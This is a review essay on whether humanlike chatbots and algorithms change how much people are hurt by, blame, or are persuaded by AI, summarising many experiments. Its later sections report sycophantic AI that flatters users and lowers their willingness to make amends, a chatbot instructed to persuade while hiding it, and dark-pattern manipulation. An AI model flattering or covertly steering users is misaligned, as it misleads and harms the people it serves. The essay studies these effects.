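The different tasks explain some of the disagreement. People naturally wonder about motives when a robot says their performance is very bad or an app triples a fare, but when a chatbot cannot book a table, most wonder only whether it works. Humanlike cues could therefore make criticism seem more hostile but a failed booking more forgivable. That would reconcile the findings on failed bookings with those from the robot boss video, but not with Crolic and colleagues' finding on a broken camera, which was also a service failure.

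Those two sets of experiments are hard to distinguish by how they measured people's reactions. Crolic and colleagues measured dissatisfaction with the chatbot, but they also measured willingness to buy, partly by asking whether people would look for a different company. That is almost the same as asking whether they would avoid this one, as the other experiments did, and angry customers were more put off by the humanlike chatbot.

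Anger is a more plausible explanation for the conflict. Crolic and colleagues found that the humanlike chatbot did worse only when customers were already angry, and did better when they were sad. Kuanr and colleagues did not try to anger people before the chat. Their participants, especially those imagining a medical problem, may have been more like worried or sad customers, and a chatbot that seemed to listen could have comforted them. The two results could therefore both be right, but no experiment has put angry customers and worried or sad ones through the same failed booking.

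Expectations could also either increase or reduce the harm. Crolic and colleagues say that people expect a humanlike chatbot to be more capable and feel let down when it fails. Kuanr and colleagues say that people expect it to be more capable of understanding them and so do not give up on it. The same belief could produce hope while a problem still seems fixable and disappointment once it doesn't. There is nothing to fix in an insult, so hope seems less relevant to Tom's case.

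Some participants in the experiments on failed bookings may also not have known that the source was a machine. Crolic and colleagues checked this in one experiment, and participants were fairly sure they had dealt with an automated chatbot. Kuanr and colleagues asked people to rate the conversation on a scale from 1 for a chatbot to 7 for a human. The humanlike chatbot in their second experiment averaged 5.28, almost the same as the human employee in their first. If many participants half-believed that a person was replying, the experiment partly tested the effect of the source label. Since people avoided the company least when a human had failed them, mistaking the chatbot for a human would have made it seem more forgivable.

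These studies hardly measured hurt. Yam and colleagues asked participants whether the robot was abusive, and most of the customer service experiments asked about satisfaction, the company or future purchases. The closest measure is the distress scale that Kuanr and colleagues used, on which the machinelike chatbot caused more distress. But that distress came from getting no help, which is very different from distress at being told you are not bright enough.

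## Whom do people blame, and can a machine wrong anyone?

People can feel hurt without blaming anyone. Tom can feel humiliated by Maya's verdict on his essay and blame nobody, as he might after losing at chess to a computer. He can also blame Maya, the company that sells the software, or the college that bought it. We therefore cannot infer from experiments on hurt whom he will blame. Blame, unlike hurt, also raises the question of whether it is justified.

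### Can a machine insult anyone?

Philosophers of language distinguish what words mean from the speech act a speaker performs by saying them. For example, "I'll be back at six" can be a promise or a threat. *Slurring as insulting* classes insults as expressive speech acts, like thanks and apologies. On this view, an insult expresses an attitude such as contempt, so it seems to need a speaker who can have such an attitude.

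Aytekin (2025), in *Should We Be Offended by AI Slurs?*, argues that a language model can generate insulting words but cannot insult anyone, because insulting requires an intention to offend, an understanding of the words, and consciousness, and language models have none of these. The consciousness requirement looks too strong even for people, since a paid heckler can insult a comedian without feeling any contempt. Requiring an intention to offend is more plausible. But whether a model ever has something like that intention depends on how it works, and we can't determine that just from knowing that its developers trained it to predict text.

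In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr considers a chatbot that promises to be more careful and then repeats its mistake. Anyone who makes a promise owes something to the person who received it, so the user seems to have a complaint, but it is unclear against whom. Many philosophers answer that the chatbot speaks on behalf of its owner. Löhr thinks that users can make sense of the exchange only by attributing the promise to the chatbot itself. Either chatbots do not really speak or we need a broader concept of responsibility, and Löhr prefers the second option. But chess players find it hard to describe a program's moves without saying that it wants their queen, and this does not show that the program wants anything. Similarly, needing to talk as if a chatbot made promises does not make it answerable for them.

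Floridi and Sanders (2004) start from effects instead. As Aytekin explains, they count a system as a moral agent if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable at a given "level of abstraction" (roughly, the set of features we choose to look at), even if it has no feelings, free will or intentions. They also distinguish being a source of moral harm from being responsible for it. A tutor program that demeans students can therefore be a source of harm that people ought to monitor, correct or switch off, even if it makes no sense to hold a grudge against it.

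### Resentment and ill will

The philosopher P. F. Strawson gave the best-known account of resentment in his essay *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). He argued that we resent people more for the ill will or indifference their conduct shows towards us than for the damage it does. This would explain why you resent someone who steps on your toe deliberately.

Strawson described two ways in which resentment can lapse. In the first, we excuse people because they did not know what they were doing or could not help it. We still expect goodwill from them, but they showed no lack of it on this occasion. In the second, we decide that someone, such as a very young child, is not yet a person from whom we can demand goodwill. We then take what Strawson called the objective attitude and think about how to manage or train them.

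Ruth probably takes the objective attitude to her marking program and reports the insult as a fault. If Tom thinks of Maya as someone who owes him a minimum of respect, the same sentence violates that expectation. Perceived personhood could therefore change whether he thinks he has been wronged, as well as how much he is hurt. It also lets him excuse the insult by deciding that Maya meant well, a judgment nobody needs to make about a marking program.

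Strawson's account explains Tom's resentment but does not show that it is correct. If Maya has no attitude towards him, he is mistaken about Maya. He is still hurt, though, and may have a legitimate complaint against somebody else.

### An accidental slur and a deliberate one

Suppose Maya calls Tom an ethnic slur. Tom would see the same text in two different cases. In the first, the model accidentally reproduces a pattern from its training data, despite the developer's careful efforts to prevent it. In the second, the developer despises students like Tom and has written hidden instructions telling Maya to use the word.

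On the speech-act view, nobody insulted Tom in the accidental case. In the deliberate case, the developer insulted him through Maya, as one might through an anonymous letter. Aytekin likewise treats an AI as a tool when someone uses it for abuse, and holds that person wholly responsible. For Floridi and Sanders, Maya is a source of the same harm and needs correcting in both cases, but in the deliberate case someone is also to blame.

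On Strawson's account, Tom has every reason to resent the malicious developer and little reason to resent the careful one. A developer who skipped the safety tests to save money would fall in between. The slur would still be an accident, but skipping the tests would show indifference to the people it might hurt, so Tom would have reason to resent carelessness rather than contempt.

Aytekin argues that people can reasonably take offence at a slur no one intended, because the word has a history of abuse and its appearance reveals prejudice in the training data. That part of the harm should be much the same whether the slur comes from Maya or from the marking program. If so, perceived personhood adds less to the harm of a slur than to the harm of a remark such as "You are not bright enough for this course", which has no such history.

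Seeing Maya as a person would mislead Tom in both cases. He would see malice in the accident, and after the deliberate slur he would resent Maya when he should resent the developer. But Ruth would miss the deliberate insult if she assumed that offensive output from software is always a malfunction.

### Outrage at biased algorithms

Most people seem to agree with Strawson that motives matter. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues had people read about a technology company that hired almost no women because the screener rated women's applications lower. The screener was either a human resources specialist or a self-learning algorithm.

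Among 770 participants, outrage averaged 73 out of 100 when the specialist discriminated and 61 when the algorithm did (*d* = 0.42). Participants also rated the algorithm as less prejudiced (59 versus 75), which statistically accounted for the difference in outrage. The difference in outrage was not significant among the first 240 participants, so the researchers recruited more, which makes a false positive more likely. However, five more experiments found the same pattern. The smallest effect among them (*d* = 0.26) came from the largest sample, about 1,500 people in the United Kingdom.

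Outrage at the algorithm also depended on who had made it. In an experiment with 783 people, some read that the algorithm's developer was known as a hostile workplace for women. They were about as outraged as those who read about a human discriminator (5.83 and 5.85 out of 7). Outrage was lower, at 4.96, among those who read that women had founded the developer and that it treated women well. As Bigman and colleagues acknowledge, people may simply have disliked the sexist company and let that dislike affect their other judgements. But the result suggests that people do not always treat an algorithm's output as mindless, perhaps because they see its makers' attitudes in it.

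In the experiment most relevant to perceived personhood, the source was always an algorithm. Some of the 737 participants read that it was "just like a human being", with its own tastes and opinions, and others read that it was a tool that computed information. The humanlike description raised ratings of prejudice from 46 to 60. But outrage was almost the same, at 51.8 for the humanlike algorithm and 52.1 for the tool. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −5 to 4.5 points on the 100-point scale, so a large effect is very unlikely.

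This result repeats, in a much larger sample, the pattern Yam and colleagues found with robot bosses. Seeing more prejudice went with about nine points more outrage, but something else about the humanlike description lowered outrage by about the same amount. Bigman and colleagues suggest that people trust and forgive humanlike machines more readily. As in the robot experiments, the link between what people perceived and how they reacted may not be causal.

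People's outrage at the company showed a different pattern. Bigman and colleagues asked 458 people how outraged they were at the company's hiring practices before and after telling them about the discrimination.

| Outrage at the company (0–100) | Human screener | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning of discrimination | 11.4 | 23.6 |
| After learning of discrimination | 60.2 | 64.5 |
| Rise | 48.7 | 40.9 |

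The rise was significantly larger with the human screener (*p* = .013), which is amplification. But the final ratings did not differ significantly, because people had disliked the use of an algorithm from the start.

Bigman and colleagues also asked 225 men whether the company was liable for intentional discrimination. Agreement averaged 67 out of 100 when a human had discriminated and 49 when an algorithm had. But the researchers stated in the question that such a claim required intentional prejudice, so someone who thinks algorithms have no prejudices could reject the claim and still hold the company responsible for carelessness.

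### What a company loses when its algorithm errs

People also seem to think less badly of a brand when an algorithm, rather than a person, makes a harmful mistake. Srinivasan and Abi (2021), in *When Algorithms Fail*, told 403 people about an investment company that relied on either algorithms or employees. Some also read that an error had lost customers money. The error lowered opinions of the company from 5.55 to 4.55 on a seven-point scale when an algorithm had made it, and from 5.31 to 3.63 when a financial manager had. The interaction was significant (*p* = .016), which is evidence that the source label amplified the error's effect. The paper also reports no overall effect of errors on opinions, which cannot be right given these averages, so the analysis may contain other mistakes.

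Srinivasan and Abi attribute the difference to perceived agency, arguing that people see less agency in an algorithm, hold it less responsible, and therefore think less badly of the brand. Their figures from 251 people who read about faulty cruise control in Fiat Chrysler cars support only part of this. Each extra point of perceived agency went with 0.39 points more responsibility, which went with a slightly lower opinion of the brand (0.11 points). But with responsibility held constant, each extra point of agency went with a higher opinion (0.31 points). On balance, people who saw more agency behind the error thought better of the brand, so low agency does not explain why the algorithm's error did less damage.

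In an experiment with 372 people, giving an algorithm a human name seemed to remove its advantage over a human manager. Participants read that a financial manager, a "financial algorithm program" or a "financial algorithm program Charles" had lost customers' money. Opinions of the company averaged 3.63 after the manager's error, 4.25 after the unnamed program's and 3.74 after Charles's. Asked how much of a possible $5 bonus they would donate to a hunger charity through the company, participants offered an average of $1.57 after the manager's error, $2.05 after the unnamed program's and $1.60 after Charles's.

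A human name therefore harmed the company almost as much as a human error did. But participants hardly saw Charles as more human than the unnamed program. When asked how far the source of the error was a human, they gave Charles an average of 4.26 out of 7 and the unnamed program 4.15. If the name did lower people's opinion of the company, it may have been for another reason, perhaps because a pet name seemed frivolous for software that handles people's savings. The differences between Charles and the unnamed program were also only modestly significant (*p* = .027 for opinions and *p* = .039 for donations). Srinivasan nevertheless concluded, as Brooks reports in *Sorry, Siri*, that a company takes a risk when it gives a program a name and a personality.

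Evidence from customer service points the other way. *Rage Against the Machine* (Pavone, Munzel and Meyer-Waarden, 2023, *Journal of Interactive Marketing*) found that customers blamed the company more when a chatbot failed them than when a human agent did. Customers thought the chatbot had no intentions and no control over what happened, so they held the company responsible instead.

These findings are compatible if people can hold a company fully responsible for its chatbot and still think less badly of it for a technical failure than for an employee's carelessness. An individual service agent can also take some of the blame away from the company, whereas a mistake by "Fiat Chrysler employees" is hard to separate from a mistake by Fiat Chrysler. A customer who has to deal with a bad chatbot may blame the company for using it, just as Bigman and colleagues' participants objected to algorithmic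 screening before anything had gone wrong.

### Does a humanlike AI take the blame for its maker?

If customers blame the company because a chatbot has no mind, making the chatbot seem more like a person might reduce that blame. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that companies could escape blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent". Pavone and colleagues suggest that humanlike visual cues may lead customers to judge the company less harshly.

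Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, tested this using stories based on real incidents, such as an algorithm that put hospital staff in the wrong order for COVID-19 vaccines. In a survey, 180 people divided responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government, and gave the AI only 8 per cent on average. People who saw more of a mind in the AI gave it a larger share and the company a smaller one.

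Joo then randomly varied the AI's description in two experiments. In the first, with 163 people, the humanlike AI was a tall 30-year-old man called Tay who had a dog and liked hiking, and participants rated each party's fault separately. In the second, with 101 people, the humanlike AI was a character called Tony who played the guitar, and participants again had to divide 100 per cent between the parties.

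| Fault assigned | Plain AI | Humanlike AI |
|---|---|---|
| Separate ratings (1–7): the AI | 2.36 | 3.03 |
| Separate ratings (1–7): the company | 5.63 | 6.04 |
| Shares of 100%: the AI | 5.8% | 10.2% |
| Shares of 100%: the company | 29.5% | 23.2% |

Both experiments suggest that people blame a humanlike AI more. Their results for the company differ, possibly because of how Joo asked the question. Joo's participants assigned shares of blame that had to add up to 100, so any extra blame for the AI had to come from someone else's share, even if the participant was as angry with the company as ever. In the other experiment, participants could blame everyone as much as they liked, and they blamed the company slightly more when the AI was humanlike. That difference was not significant, but its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.04 points to a rise of 0.83, so any reduction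 in the company's blame was probably very small.

The evidence from the divided shares is also weak. Joo used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference in only one direction, and neither result would be significant in an ordinary two-tailed test. Joo had not predicted that the company, rather than the programmer or the government, would benefit. Participants also read that Tony had "situational awareness" and could make intentional decisions. If that is true, Tony had more control over what happened, so giving him more of the blame could be a sensible inference from the story.

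In a larger experiment, reported in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 718 Americans several pages about language models or recommendation systems, written in either humanlike or neutral language. For example, the humanlike version referred to how models "think", while the neutral one referred to the mechanisms behind them. Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility for various harms.

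Across both technologies, Bayesian analyses favoured the wording having no effect on any of the three rankings. For language models alone, the evidence favoured no effect on the developer's ranking but was inconclusive about the AI's and the user's. However, the rankings may not be very sensitive. Another 97 people read alarming articles about the dangers of AI, which strongly changed their views of its effect on society but did not clearly change whom they held responsible. The experiment also concerned how journalists and companies describe AI, and a chatbot that talks to someone as Maya every evening could have a larger effect.

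Some people blame the AI itself when a language model causes harm. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as one where an AI system had deleted a business's data. Thirty-six per cent gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. One juror gave the AI 65 per cent of the fault and none to the company, which the juror thought had not been directly involved in the deletion.

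The share of fault that jurors gave the AI correlated only weakly with how much of a mind they saw in the AI systems they used every day (0.12 for agency and 0.11 for capacity for experience). These ratings concerned different systems from those in the stories, so they are an imperfect measure of what jurors thought about the AI they were blaming.

Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that an AI is not a legal person, so they had to divide the fault again without it. One juror had given 15 per cent to the AI, 40 to the company that deployed it, 35 to the user and 10 to the victim. This juror then lowered the company's share to 30 per cent and raised the user's to 45 and the victim's to 25. In 73 per cent of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, some of its share went to the user or the victim rather than to the company. That figure includes jurors who scaled up everyone else's share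 in proportion. In 27 per cent of cases, the user or the victim received more than this scaling would explain. The experiment shows that blame placed on an AI may not go to the company when the AI cannot pay. However, some jurors may have changed their minds for unrelated reasons, and the experiment did not compare humanlike systems with machinelike ones.

Manipulation may make it especially hard to tell who is responsible. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) examined how people react to "dark patterns" in a chatbot's replies, meaning designs that steer users against their own interests. Earlier research on ordinary websites found that users overwhelmingly blame the company or its designers. With chatbots, many participants still blamed the company, but when the model's reasoning was opaque, 13 blamed the model, 11 the company and 2 the user. The numbers are small, and a chatbot differs from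 a website in many ways besides seeming more like a person. Still, people who feel manipulated in a conversation may naturally blame the chatbot they were talking to.

### Judging a story and being the victim

Almost all of this evidence comes from people who read about harm to someone else or imagined it happening to them. Srinivasan and Abi measured some real behaviour, in that participants gave up part of their own payment or wrote unpaid advice for a company, but most of the errors were fictional. In one of their experiments, however, a fault interrupted the participants' own online task. Those told that an algorithm had caused it were more willing to start again than those told that a human had.

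People may excuse machines more in imagined encounters than in real ones, as Zhou and colleagues' comparison of the two suggested. Someone reading a story can also concentrate on judging it, whereas someone who has just been insulted may be too upset to divide up the blame.

In Bigman and colleagues' British sample, men were clearly less outraged when an algorithm discriminated against women than when a person did. Among women, this difference was smaller and narrowly missed significance (*p* = .052), and the sexes differed significantly in the size of the effect (*p* = .025). This is only a hint about how victims might react, because the researchers had not planned the comparison and the women had only read about discrimination. But the women did belong to the group that the algorithm had treated unfairly. Ruth may likewise be less willing to excuse the marking program than someone who only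 reads about what it wrote to her.

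## Does the same message persuade more when the AI seems like a person?

An insult can change Ruth's plans without hurting her or giving her a grievance. Perceived personhood may affect this kind of influence quite differently from hurt or blame, because an argument can persuade no matter who makes it. If Maya shows Tom that most students with his marks fail the advanced course, the figures are equally good evidence whether or not Maya has a mind.

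*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why a machine may be more persuasive than a person. People feel less pressured by something with few social cues, so they argue back less. They can change their minds in front of a machine without losing face. Many also assume that machines are accurate and impartial, an assumption called the machine heuristic. On the other hand, people may listen more to someone who seems to understand their situation or whose approval they want.

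### Liking, believing and acting

Many studies of this question measured what people thought of a text, not whether it changed their minds. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) showed raters pairs of persuasive texts, one by a person and one by an AI, and asked which supported its argument better. Raters chose the human text 48.9 per cent of the time without labels, 63.7 per cent with correct labels, and 31.6 per cent with swapped labels. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a similar experiment, in which people judged identical arguments less persuasive when they carried an AI label.

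People can look down on an argument's author and still change their opinion. Researchers can tell whether the argument persuaded them only by measuring their opinions before and after they read it.

An experiment on beliefs may also be a poor guide to what people will do, such as whether Tom will drop the course. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than ten percentage points, but the conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures.

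### The same message under different labels

*Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (Huang and Wang, 2023) pooled 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and human communicators. AI was less effective at changing people's intentions, but its effects on attitudes and behaviour did not differ significantly from those of humans. The AI communicators ranged from virtual assistants to robot journalists and AI doctors, so the average could hide opposing effects. The review appeared in August 2023, too early to include much research on modern chatbots.

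A newer review, *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans (*g* = 0.02). But it did not test whether identical words persuade more when the AI seems like a person.

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. They kept the wording of each message identical but told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. On average, the messages moved support for the policy by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Messages labeled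 as AI-written moved support 1.04 points less than those labeled as human-written, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The paper's title overstates this result. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 2.89 points less movement with the AI label to 0.80 points more, so the label could have reduced the messages' effect by almost a third. Gallegos and colleagues concede that they may have missed a small difference. When they excluded participants who did not believe the label, the gap grew to 1.82 points but narrowly missed significance (*p* = .063).

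In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested whether labeling a chatbot's content as AI-generated changes how much it persuades. In July 2026, they had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Some participants saw a prominent notice, before and throughout the conversation, that the content was AI-generated. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without the notice and 13.1 points with it. Showing that a label makes no practical difference requires an equivalence test, and theirs ruled out any difference larger than the 3.7-point limit they had set in advance.

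However, 98 to 99 per cent of participants in every group, including those who saw no notice, knew they had been talking to an AI, so participants learned nothing new from the notice. The experiment shows that reminding people that they are talking to an AI does not protect them from it, but it can't show what would have happened if they had thought it was a person.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tried to make an AI seem like a person. They asked 955 people to describe a conspiracy theory or other poorly supported belief they held. Participants then had a two-round conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which tried to talk them out of it. Half expected to talk to an AI and half expected "an expert". The researchers also varied whether the model wrote in a neutral or a humanlike style.

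Confidence fell by about ten points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and five for other beliefs. Neither the label nor the style had a significant effect, and a Bayesian analysis favoured a model without them by a factor of about 518,000. That factor overstates the evidence against any single effect because the analysis removed six terms at once: the label, the style and four interactions. Split equally, the evidence comes to a factor of about nine per term, which is moderate. Judging from the precision of the paper's other estimates, the experiment rules out a label effect of more than about four points, but not one of two or three.

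The label was also not very convincing. Among participants who expected an expert, 45 per cent later described their partner in a way that implied a human, and 21 per cent suspected an AI. The rest wrote too little to tell.

### When a human label made a difference

Ballot and colleagues used a more elaborate deception and got a different result. Their 554 participants came from the United States and Britain, had negative attitudes toward COVID-19 vaccines and believed a conspiracy theory about the disease. One group knew they were debating the theory with an AI. A second group thought they were debating a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, and the researchers added backstories and delays to make this believable. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, wrote the replies for both groups. A third group discussed the fire department.

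Confidence in the theory fell by about 13 points with the human label and 7 with the AI label, although Ballot and colleagues had predicted that the AI label would work better. Participants also saw the supposed human as more neutral (*d* = 0.52) and less threatening to their freedom to decide for themselves (*d* = 0.26), the reverse of what the machine heuristic implies.

The exclusions make the size of the effect uncertain. Ballot and colleagues removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, about a third of those given the human label. People who see through a deception may be harder to persuade of anything, and no equivalent check removed such people from the AI group. If the 87 had shifted by the same seven points as the AI group, including them would reduce the gap from 5.9 points to about 4.0. If they had not shifted at all, the gap would be about 1.7.

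The table shows how much an AI label increased or reduced persuasion in the experiments that report a confidence interval. A negative number means the label made the message less persuasive. The interval for Rauchfleisch and Jungherr is approximate because they report a 90 per cent interval.

| Experiment | AI label compared with | Difference (points out of 100) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
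| Gallegos and colleagues, policy messages | Human expert | −1.0 | −2.9 to 0.8 |
| Gallegos and colleagues, policy messages | No label | 0.1 | −1.7 to 2.0 |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, policy conversations | No label | 0.1 | −2.4 to 2.5 |
| Ballot and colleagues, COVID-19 conspiracies | Human | −5.9 | −9.2 to −2.6 |

In both comparisons with a human label, the estimate favours the human, and the intervals overlap slightly. An advantage of two or three points would be consistent with both, and the experiment by Boissin and colleagues does not rule it out. The advantage may also depend on the topic. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people pay more attention to the source when their own health is at stake, and that attitudes towards chatbots had become more negative by the time they ran their study.

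Another possibility is that the AI's tone sounded wrong for a chatbot. To keep the wording comparable, Ballot and colleagues had the model write like a person under both labels, which made it less polite. That bluntness is normal for a student, but participants may have found it jarring from a chatbot.

AI labels have clearer effects on pictures than on written arguments. *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that a label on an AI-generated image reduced belief in what the image implied by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in another. A photograph is evidence only if somebody took it, so labeling an image as AI-generated removes its value as evidence. Telling readers that an AI wrote an argument about student-athletes doesn't take away any of the argument's evidence.

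### Seeing an intention to persuade

People seem to find an electric shock more painful when they think someone meant it unkindly, but a message less convincing when they see that someone is trying to persuade them.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested this with a third group, who saw both the AI notice and the chatbot's instructions to argue for the policy and hide that it was doing so. This group's support for the policy rose by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other two groups. Participants also found the conversation more manipulative, by 0.62 points on a seven-point scale, and were more critical of the campaign behind it, but they were hardly any angrier.

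Humanlike cues could therefore make a manipulative chatbot less persuasive if they lead people to wonder about its motives. But the instructions revealed the motives of the campaign rather than any motives of the chatbot, and also revealed an attempt at concealment. A friendly name and face may instead suggest good intentions.

Suspicion of bias has a similar effect. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, participants found a model less persuasive (*d* = −0.31) after the researchers made it seem politically biased. If a machine's advantage is that it seems neutral, it can evidently lose that advantage even though it is still a machine.

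People can also cite a chatbot's humanlike traits as a reason to dismiss what it tells them. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) describes transcripts from an earlier experiment in which a chatbot argued against conspiracy theories. Some participants resisted by treating the chatbot as naive, and one complained that it saw everything as "sunshine and rainbows". Wardle and colleagues call this negative anthropomorphism. The transcripts can't show whether naivety was the real reason for resisting or a convenient objection, but they suggest that seeming like a person doesn't help a chatbot persuade if it seems like a naive one.

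### Humanlike names, manners and wording

The largest experiment on humanlike cues measured trust rather than persuasion. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States chatted with GPT-4o about everyday subjects such as food. They all knew it was an AI. The most humanlike version had a name such as Alex and a human emoji, varied its response speed, wrote informally and expressed warm interest in the user. The least humanlike version had a robot emoji and kept to the facts.

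Participants rated the first version 0.39 points more humanlike than the second on a five-point scale (95 per cent interval 0.25 to 0.52). They then played a trust game, deciding how many of 100 points to entrust to the AI. They entrusted almost the same amount to both versions (*d* = 0.002), and an equivalence test ruled out a difference of more than 0.20 standard deviations. But they sent more messages to the humanlike version (*d* = 0.25), and a chatbot that keeps people talking has more chances to influence them, even if each message is no more convincing.

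The humanlike version seemed no more competent or intelligent, which Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest is why trust did not rise. It also seemed no more conscious, so the cues may have changed its manner but not how much of a mind people saw in it. An earlier study by the same team, with 1,100 people in ten countries, is consistent with this. When asked about consciousness in the questionnaire, 75 per cent of participants rated the chatbot as conscious. But when asked in an open question what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5 per cent mentioned consciousness, while 32 per cent mentioned the flow of the conversation.

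The averages may hide differences between countries. Brazilians reported more trust in the humanlike chatbot, while Japanese participants reported less trust in a version that had a human name and informal manner but little warmth. These comparisons were exploratory, with about 100 people per version in each country and many outcomes, so some differences could easily be due to chance. A chat about food also gives people little reason to be wary, so they might react differently if someone used a chatbot to try to take their savings.

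Two German experiments suggest that describing an AI as machinelike can help when people have been hearing about the dangers of AI. In the first, *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026), 862 people read an article about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors. Different versions praised the chatbot's precision, its empathy or neither, and each emphasised either the risks or the benefits of AI.

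After the article about risks, praise for precision raised trust by 0.48 points on a seven-point scale (0.23 to 0.74), compared with no description. Praise for empathy raised it by 0.28 points (0.03 to 0.54), but this was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. Praise for precision may not have worked better than praise for empathy, since the 0.20-point gap between them could well be chance. After the article about benefits, neither description increased trust, perhaps because people need reassurance about a machine only when something has worried them.

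In the second experiment, 868 people used a chatbot to learn about brain–computer interfaces. Half used Kai, which had a human avatar and a warm style, and the rest used InfoBot, which had a picture of a chip and wrote concisely. Participants felt more of a personal connection with Kai (by 0.54 points) but did not trust it more. After an article about the risks of AI, trust was 0.15 points lower with Kai than with InfoBot (interval −0.37 to 0.07), so any gain in trust was probably very small. The result was similar after an article about benefits.

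As in the experiments with robot bosses, the analysis found an indirect effect but no total effect. Kai gave people a stronger sense of being with someone, which was associated with 0.26 points more trust. Something else about Kai, or about the people who felt that presence, more than cancelled this out.

Kai and InfoBot also wrote in different styles, as did the two versions of GPT-4o, so each experiment compared whole personas rather than the same message from two speakers. That is close to the choice a designer faces, but a humanlike name could have helped while chatty wording hurt.

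### Intelligence, consciousness and taking advice

Cues may matter less than the kind of mind people attribute to the AI. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 Americans to rate how capable ChatGPT was of twenty mental states. Some concerned intelligence, such as planning, reasoning and memory, and others concerned experience, such as fear, pleasure and guilt. Participants also rated how conscious ChatGPT was.

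In a separate task, the participants answered forty questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what was supposedly ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice really came from earlier participants and was right only 62 per cent of the time. When it contradicted their answer, people switched 58 per cent of the time, which left them no more accurate than before.

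People who thought ChatGPT was more intelligent followed its advice much more often, while those who thought it had more capacity for experience followed it slightly less often. Believing it was conscious also had a weak negative correlation with following its advice (−0.10), and a Bayesian analysis gave strong evidence against a positive correlation. So seeing ChatGPT as conscious does not seem to make people more likely to follow its advice.

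However, people who thought ChatGPT was more conscious did report more trust in its advice in general (a correlation of 0.25). If Colombatto and colleagues had relied on reported trust, they would have concluded the opposite. This is a good reason to be cautious about studies that ask people how much they trust a humanlike AI without giving them a decision to make.

These beliefs were not randomised, so other differences between people may explain the results. People who find ChatGPT useful may both think it intelligent and take its advice, and people who know little about the technology may be more likely to think it conscious. The questions were also purely factual. Whether an AI can feel is irrelevant to a question about the population of Colombia, but it might matter a good deal to someone asking whether to leave a partner.

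Ballot and colleagues also asked participants in the AI group how much agency the chatbot had, and the answers had no correlation with belief change (0.02). This seems to conflict with the result for intelligence, but Ballot and colleagues asked whether the AI had acted intentionally and could have chosen otherwise, while Colombatto and colleagues mostly asked about abilities. People may defer to a machine because it seems clever, without caring whether it means what it writes. Intention should be the part of agency that matters most for insults, so seeming more intelligent could make a chatbot more persuasive without making its insults more hurtful.

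### Flattery and bad advice

Most of these experiments used honest arguments for conclusions that reasonable people hold. Flattery is a better test of harmful influence because it can mislead people even while they enjoy it.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with users or flatter them excessively. In one experiment, 804 people read about a conflict in which online readers had judged one person in the wrong. Participants imagined being that person and read an AI's response, which either endorsed what the person had done or agreed with the online readers. Those who read the endorsement rated themselves 2.07 points more in the right on a seven-point scale (1.75 to 2.39). They were also 1.34 points less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

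In a second experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI. The effects were smaller than in the first experiment but in the same direction. People who talked to the sycophantic AI felt 1.03 points more in the right (0.81 to 1.26) and were 0.49 points less willing to make amends. In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic responses about 9 per cent higher in quality and trusted the sycophantic AI more, so anyone relying on complaints to find harmful advice would probably miss this kind.

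The first experiment also varied whether the responses were humanlike or machinelike in style, although participants knew that all of them came from an AI. Because harmful and harmless advice appeared in both styles, this design can test whether a humanlike style amplifies harm. Cheng and colleagues report that the effects of sycophancy held across styles, so flattery can work without a humanlike style.

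A humanlike style could have made the flattery a quarter more effective, and the experiment might well have missed it. Given the precision of the main result, the margin of error for an interaction between flattery and style would be roughly 0.6 points either way. Participants also judged flattery aimed at a character in a story, so the AI's manner may have moved them less than it would someone being praised for their own behaviour.

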